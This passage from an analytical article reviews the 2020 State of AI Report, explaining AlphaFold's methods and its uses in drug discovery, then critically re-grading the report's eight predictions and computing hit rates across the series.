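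*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. The team found 2,212 studies, selected 62 that met basic standards and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had used X-rays of adults with Covid-19 and of small children without it, so a model could do well on the data by telling adults from children.

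Hogarth and Benaich had warned about medical imaging in general, writing that less than 1% of 20,000 recent studies had good enough design and reporting. The warning was justified, but the number is misleading. It appears to come from a 2019 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Liu, Faes and colleagues, who screened about 20,500 search results and kept 82. The reviewers rejected most of the others for being off topic, not for poor quality. Only 25 of the 82 studies had tested their model on data from outside the original sample, which is a fairer figure to cite.

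### How AlphaFold works

The deck's text names AlphaFold only once, in a prediction that DeepMind, Google's sister company, would make a major breakthrough in biology "beyond AlphaFold". The result that made AlphaFold famous came on 30 November 2020, about two months after the deck came out. Hogarth and Benaich counted that result as fulfilling the prediction.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape can take months or years. According to the deck, 24 million sequences were known but only 167,000 structures had been measured. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, groups try to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

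The first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. It used a convolutional network, a design widely used for images, to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids. One important clue came from related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close, because a change in one often has to make up for a change in the other. A separate procedure then bent a model of the chain until its distances matched the predictions as closely as possible.

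AlphaFold 2 produces the structure itself. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*:

1. The program finds related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table. It sets up a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids.
2. A network based on attention passes information back and forth between the tables. It also compares amino acids in threes: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
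3. Another network uses the result to place and turn each amino acid in space, which gives the positions of the atoms.
4. The program feeds its answer back in and repeats the process several times to improve it.

DeepMind trained these parts together, using errors in the final structure to adjust all of them. It had trained the first AlphaFold's network only to predict distances and angles, without feedback from errors in the finished structure.

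Clark, in *Import AI 226*, a newsletter by one of the deck's reviewers, gave the average error at CASP14 as about 1.6 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. This is a root-mean-square error. It comes from laying the predicted structure over the measured one, squaring the distance between each pair of matching atoms, averaging the squares and taking the square root. One badly placed loop can raise it a lot, so CASP mainly uses another measure, GDT:

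GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their measured position, P2 the percentage within 2, and so on. A prediction with 80% within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all within 4 would score 94. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and CASP's organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory methods. Its median on the hardest proteins was 87, compared with about 60 for the first AlphaFold on the hardest proteins of 2018.

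Clark called the result profound but said later systems would have to show how proteins move. The structural biologist Peijun Zhang added that large structures made of many parts, such as ribosomes, remained a big challenge. About half a year later, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had a system nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2, Hogarth and Benaich reported in 2021.

### From protein structures to drugs

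DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of predicted structures in July 2021, with about 350,000 entries. It covered nearly all human proteins, but only 58% of the amino acids in them had confident predictions. Many of the rest belong to stretches that have no fixed shape. Hogarth and Benaich reported a plan to increase the number of known structures more than 700-fold by the end of 2021, which would have meant well over 100 million. The database grew past that in July 2022, to more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, and Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

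The evidence on drug discovery is more mixed, because a protein's shape alone does not show which molecules will bind to it. To predict binding, researchers often use docking programs, which try out molecules in a protein structure and score the fit. Wong and colleagues (2022) tested docking with AlphaFold structures of 296 bacterial proteins and 218 antibacterial compounds. For the proteins with laboratory measurements, the predictions were no better than chance. Docking with measured structures did about as badly, so the main problem was the docking, not AlphaFold.

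Lyu and colleagues had better results in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024). They used both predicted and measured structures to search for molecules that bind to two brain receptors, then tested hundreds of the molecules in the laboratory. The predicted structures led to about as many successes as the measured ones. This is good evidence, though from only two receptors, that AlphaFold can help when nobody has measured a structure.

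AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs presented in 2024, predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecule attached to it. It placed the molecule correctly in about three-quarters of a standard set of test cases. But *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (Škrinjar et al., 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 and similar systems did much worse when the test cases were unlike their training data. Drug developers often need predictions for such cases because they are looking for new molecules and new places on a protein to target.

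## The eight predictions, their grades and what happened next

Hogarth and Benaich ended the 2020 report with eight predictions for the following twelve months. In the next edition, published on 12 October 2021, they graded five of them "Yes", one "Sort of" and two "No".

| Prediction, in substance | Grade | Evidence the authors gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The first language model with 10 trillion parameters appears | Yes | Microsoft showed it could train models of up to 32 trillion parameters |
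| 2. Attention-based networks achieve the best results in computer vision | Yes | Vision Transformers ranked first on ImageNet |
| 3. A large company changes strategy and closes its AI laboratory | Sort of | Alibaba's AI lab faded away in a reorganisation |
| 4. Chinese and European defence AI start-ups together raise over $100 million | No | Funding had not reached this level "yet" |
| 5. A leading AI drug-discovery start-up goes public or sells for over $1 billion | Yes | Recursion and Exscientia both listed on Nasdaq |
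| 6. DeepMind goes beyond AlphaFold with a major breakthrough in structural biology and drug discovery | Yes | AlphaFold 2 |
| 7. Facebook makes a major breakthrough in 3D computer vision for augmented and virtual reality | No | Nothing major |
| 8. NVIDIA does not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Yes | The deal had missed its deadline and regulators were investigating it |

Three of the five "Yes" grades look doubtful when compared with the predictions' original wording. When the grades were given, nobody had trained a language model of the predicted size, DeepMind had not shown a breakthrough in drug discovery, and the Arm deal was still pending.

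### The 10-trillion-parameter model

The 2020 deck predicted "the first 10 trillion parameter model". The scorecard changed this to a "dense" model, which made the prediction harder to fulfil, and still accepted software written by Microsoft researchers as sufficient evidence. The software could hold such a model in memory and run the training calculations on it, but Microsoft had not trained one.

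Memory was an obstacle. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) put the requirement at 20 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its next adjustment and several running figures that the training method keeps, so a model with 32 trillion parameters needs 640 terabytes. The 512 NVIDIA V100 chips in the paper's test had only 16 terabytes of their own memory, but the solid-state drives in the same machines held about 900. ZeRO-Infinity keeps the model on the drives and moves each part to the chips shortly before they need it. The chips fetch different slices of a layer simultaneously, and the program loads the next layers while the chips work on the current one.

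This left the problem of computing time. With 10 trillion parameters, each chip managed 43 trillion operations per second. Training such a model on as much text as GPT-3 would take 6 operations per parameter for each of 3 × 10^11 tokens, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations in total, which would keep the 512 chips busy for about 26 years. Rajbhandari and colleagues wrote that training at this scale in a reasonable time would need "massive leaps in compute". Hogarth and Benaich added on the scorecard that it was unclear whether such models would learn better than existing ones. But another slide in their 2021 deck lists the largest language model in any language as Wudao, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with 1.75 trillion parameters.

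A model of the predicted size did appear that October. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for text and images that Alibaba trained on 512 V100 chips in about ten days. The model is sparse, meaning that it sends each token to only some of the 10,240 small networks, called experts, in each of its 48 layers. Each expert has about 20 million parameters. To save time, the team first trained a single set of parameters that all 48 layers shared, then gave each layer its own copy and trained the copies separately. A training step took 14 seconds in the first stage and about 180 in the second.

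M6-10T learned more from each example than Alibaba's earlier model with 1 trillion parameters, but Lin and colleagues left open whether it would do better on practical tasks. M6-10T arguably fits the prediction's original wording, although it came just after the twelve months ended. It does not fit the scorecard's wording because it is not dense. The fair grade was "No", though the prediction nearly came true.

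The prediction is harder to check against today's models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading ones, but training compute gives some indication. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would take 1.2 × 10^28 operations. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, less than 1/120 of that amount, so they are very unlikely to be dense models of that size.

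### Transformers in computer vision

The second prediction came true in October 2020, the same month the report came out, when Google researchers published the Vision Transformer. This network classifies images using attention instead of the convolutions that had dominated the field. A convolution is a small filter that slides across the image, so the network combines neighbouring pixels first.

Attention compares every element of its input with every other, which is impractical for single pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and so about 2.5 billion pairs. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this by cutting the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives

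N = H × W / P^2

patches. With P = 16 the example has 196 patches and only about 38,000 pairs. The network turns the pixel values of each patch into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with a word, and adds learned numbers that mark the patch's position. It also adds one extra element to the sequence. An ordinary transformer then processes everything, and a final layer uses the extra element to name the object.

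The largest Vision Transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet. The best earlier network, a convolutional one called Noisy Student, had reached 88.4%, or 88.5% in a slightly improved version. The margin is tiny, but the Vision Transformer needed only about a fifth of the computing time for its main training. It also beat the previous best on several other tests, including CIFAR-100, where it scored 94.55% against 93.51%.

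These results depended on 303 million images from a private Google collection, and few universities could have repeated the experiment. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their models on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, the models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. A convolutional network's design assumes that nearby pixels are related, whereas a transformer has to learn this from data.

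The prediction deserved its "Yes", but the reason on the scorecard was already out of date. Two slides later, Hogarth and Benaich reported that a Vision Transformer had reached 90.45% on ImageNet and that CoAtNet had then taken first place with 90.88%. CoAtNet combines attention with convolutions, so it still counts as "attention-based".

The prediction was less bold than it may seem, because Hogarth and Benaich's 2020 deck already had a slide on DETR, a system that finds objects in pictures by applying a transformer to the output of a convolutional network. According to the slide, DETR matched the best object detectors with half the compute. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* describes the prediction as probably the series' best by consequence. It also points out that the prediction came before the Vision Transformer, which is true, but the gap was a few weeks at most.

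### Alibaba's laboratory and the defence start-ups

For the third prediction, the scorecard has one sentence about Alibaba, with no date or source. A laboratory that "fizzles out" in a reorganisation has not quite shut down, so "Sort of" is a reasonable grade for the half about a laboratory closing. The other half, that the parent company would change its strategy, is more doubtful, because Alibaba staff published M6-10T in the same month as the grade, which suggests the company was not giving up on AI research.

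The fourth prediction was that American military spending would prompt a wave of investment in Chinese and European defence start-ups. Hogarth and Benaich graded it strictly, giving themselves a "No" because the total had not reached $100 million, though they did not say how much the companies had raised. In November 2021, about a month too late to count, the German defence company Helsing raised about €100 million from the investment firm of Spotify founder Daniel Ek. That round alone would have been enough. Torsten Reil, one of Helsing's founders, had reviewed the 2020 report.

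### Recursion and Exscientia

The fifth prediction is the clearest success. Hogarth and Benaich had named Recursion and Exscientia as examples, and both companies went public within the year. Recursion raised $436 million in April 2021, and Exscientia followed on 1 October, exactly a year after the deck. In *What's big in A.I. this year*, Kahn (2021) put Recursion's valuation at $3.1 billion and Exscientia's at more than $3 billion. The prediction's wording is unclear about whether the $1 billion threshold applied to a flotation or only to a sale, but both companies were valued well above it.

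When they went public, Recursion had four drugs in human trials and Exscientia had three. None of these drugs was close to approval, so the high valuations reflected investors' hopes. A few months later, Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, one of Exscientia's three. Recursion bought Exscientia in 2024 for about $688 million in shares, less than a quarter of Exscientia's value when it went public.

### DeepMind and Facebook

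AlphaFold 2 fully justifies the structural biology half of the sixth grade. Despite its name, its design was new enough to count as "beyond AlphaFold". But the prediction also mentioned drug discovery, and the scorecard includes no evidence for that. DeepMind's closest work by October 2021 was a version of AlphaFold retrained to predict how proteins fit together. Kahn reported that it was highly accurate in 23% of cases when the two proteins were dissimilar. That could help drug developers, but it is still structural biology. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, didn't announce its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, until November.

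The series' website now defines a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". By that definition, the sixth prediction was a partial. But Hogarth and Benaich may have meant "structural biology and drug discovery" as a loose name for one field, in which case AlphaFold 2 was arguably important enough to earn full marks. The wording allows both readings, which is a weakness in a prediction.

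The Facebook prediction has a similar problem, because "major breakthrough" has no agreed threshold, but nobody is likely to dispute the "No". Other groups advanced 3D vision that year. The 2021 deck has a slide on neural radiance fields, a method that learns the colour and density of each point in a scene from several photographs and can then draw the scene from new angles. Another slide reports that researchers from Oxford, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Intel achieved record results on 3D scans. Facebook's main entry in the vision slides is SEER, which learned from a billion ordinary Instagram pictures.

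### NVIDIA and Arm

Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, including competitors of NVIDIA. Its owner, SoftBank, agreed in September 2020 to sell it to NVIDIA for $40 billion. Hogarth and Benaich had good reasons to doubt that the sale would go through. Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Arm, argued that it would destroy the company's neutrality and let the American government decide who could use its designs. The deck also lists six international takeovers in the chip industry that governments had ruled on since 2016, five of which they had blocked.

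The grade came too early, however. According to the scorecard, the acquisition "has not completed by its deadline", but Arm (2020) had announced that completion would take about 18 months, until March 2022, so in October 2021 the companies still had five months left. Hogarth and Benaich may have meant the end of their own twelve-month prediction period, but then the prediction was almost certain to come true, because the companies did not expect to finish by then. The prediction's wording, "does not end up completing", more naturally refers to the final outcome, which nobody yet knew.

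Kahn called the prediction "half-right" for this reason. He also described it as a forecast that regulators would block the deal, which is narrower than what the deck predicted. Later entries in MergerLinks (2020), a database of takeovers, show that the European Union opened an investigation on 27 October 2021 and that the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the deal in early December. SoftBank (2022) announced on 8 February 2022 that the two sides had ended the agreement because of "significant regulatory challenges". Hogarth and Benaich were right about the outcome, but they had claimed success four months before it was known.

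### Hit rates

Five hits out of eight give a strict hit rate of 62.5%. Counting the Alibaba prediction as half a hit raises the rate to 5.5 out of 8, or 69%. Marking the first prediction as a miss lowers these figures to 50% and 56%. If the DeepMind prediction also counts as half a hit, and the Arm prediction stays a hit because it eventually came true, the half-credit rate is 50%.

Eight predictions are too few to measure anyone's skill. If each had the same chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the strict rate would run from about 31% to 86%. The whole series gives a better basis. State of AI Report (2026) publishes the number of hits, partials and misses for each year, which give these rates:

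| Year of predictions | Full hits | Strict rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 of 8 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 of 8 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 of 9 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 45% |
| All years | 33 of 69 | 48% | 57% |

For all 69 predictions, the 95% interval on the strict rate is roughly 36% to 59%. By the authors' own grades, 2020 was their second-best year. But one prediction changes the 2020 rate by 12.5 percentage points, so 2020's lead over most other years could easily be luck.

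The website also breaks down the results up to the 2024 edition by subject. Predictions about industry did best, at 75% with half credit, while those about geopolitics and investment reached only 38%. Some groups are very small. The 67% for biology comes from three predictions, and the two hits are the drug-company flotations and AlphaFold 2.

The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users how many of the eight predictions Hogarth and Benaich would judge true. In *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 people took part and the median answer was 4, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 3 and 4.95. Hogarth and Benaich judged 5 true, slightly more than the median forecast.

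The comparison has limits. The question opened on 10 November 2020, when the Vision Transformer was already public, and closed on 31 December, a month after the AlphaFold 2 result, so forecasters who followed the news could count on two correct predictions. They were also predicting how the authors would grade themselves, so the result doesn't show that the grades were right. A "No" for the first prediction would have brought the total to exactly 4.

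### Self-grading and missing probabilities

Hogarth and Benaich wrote the predictions, chose the evidence and awarded the grades. An independent judge would have been most useful for interpreting vague terms such as "major breakthrough", and for deciding whether being able to train a model counts as having trained one.

A second weakness is that they gave no probabilities. With probabilities, anyone could calculate a Brier score, which is the average of

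(p − o)^2

over all the predictions. Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who had given 90% to the collapse of the Arm deal would score 0.01 on it, while one who had given 50% would score 0.25. On the State of AI scorecard both would simply have a hit. Nor can readers check whether events that the authors thought likely happened more often than those they thought unlikely.

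The website answers some of this criticism. It acknowledges that grading "involves judgment" and advises readers to be suspicious of partial grades. It also publishes a reason for each verdict so that others can dispute it, and the reason given for the first 2020 grade shows that the grade was too generous. The website argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern events that rarely happen in any given year. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if so, but nobody can tell how unlikely the events were without stated probabilities or outside estimates. Some of the 2020 predictions were fairly safe, including the one about transformers moving into vision and, if it covered only twelve months, the one about the Arm deal.

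The website's further claim that the original wording is "never edited after publication" is not quite accurate. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the 2020 predictions as they first appeared, without "dense", but the authors awarded the grade on the 2021 scorecard, which included the word. The website's list also has a 2023 prediction that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note beside it, the 2024 deck had "broadened" the wording to this, and the prediction counts as a hit.
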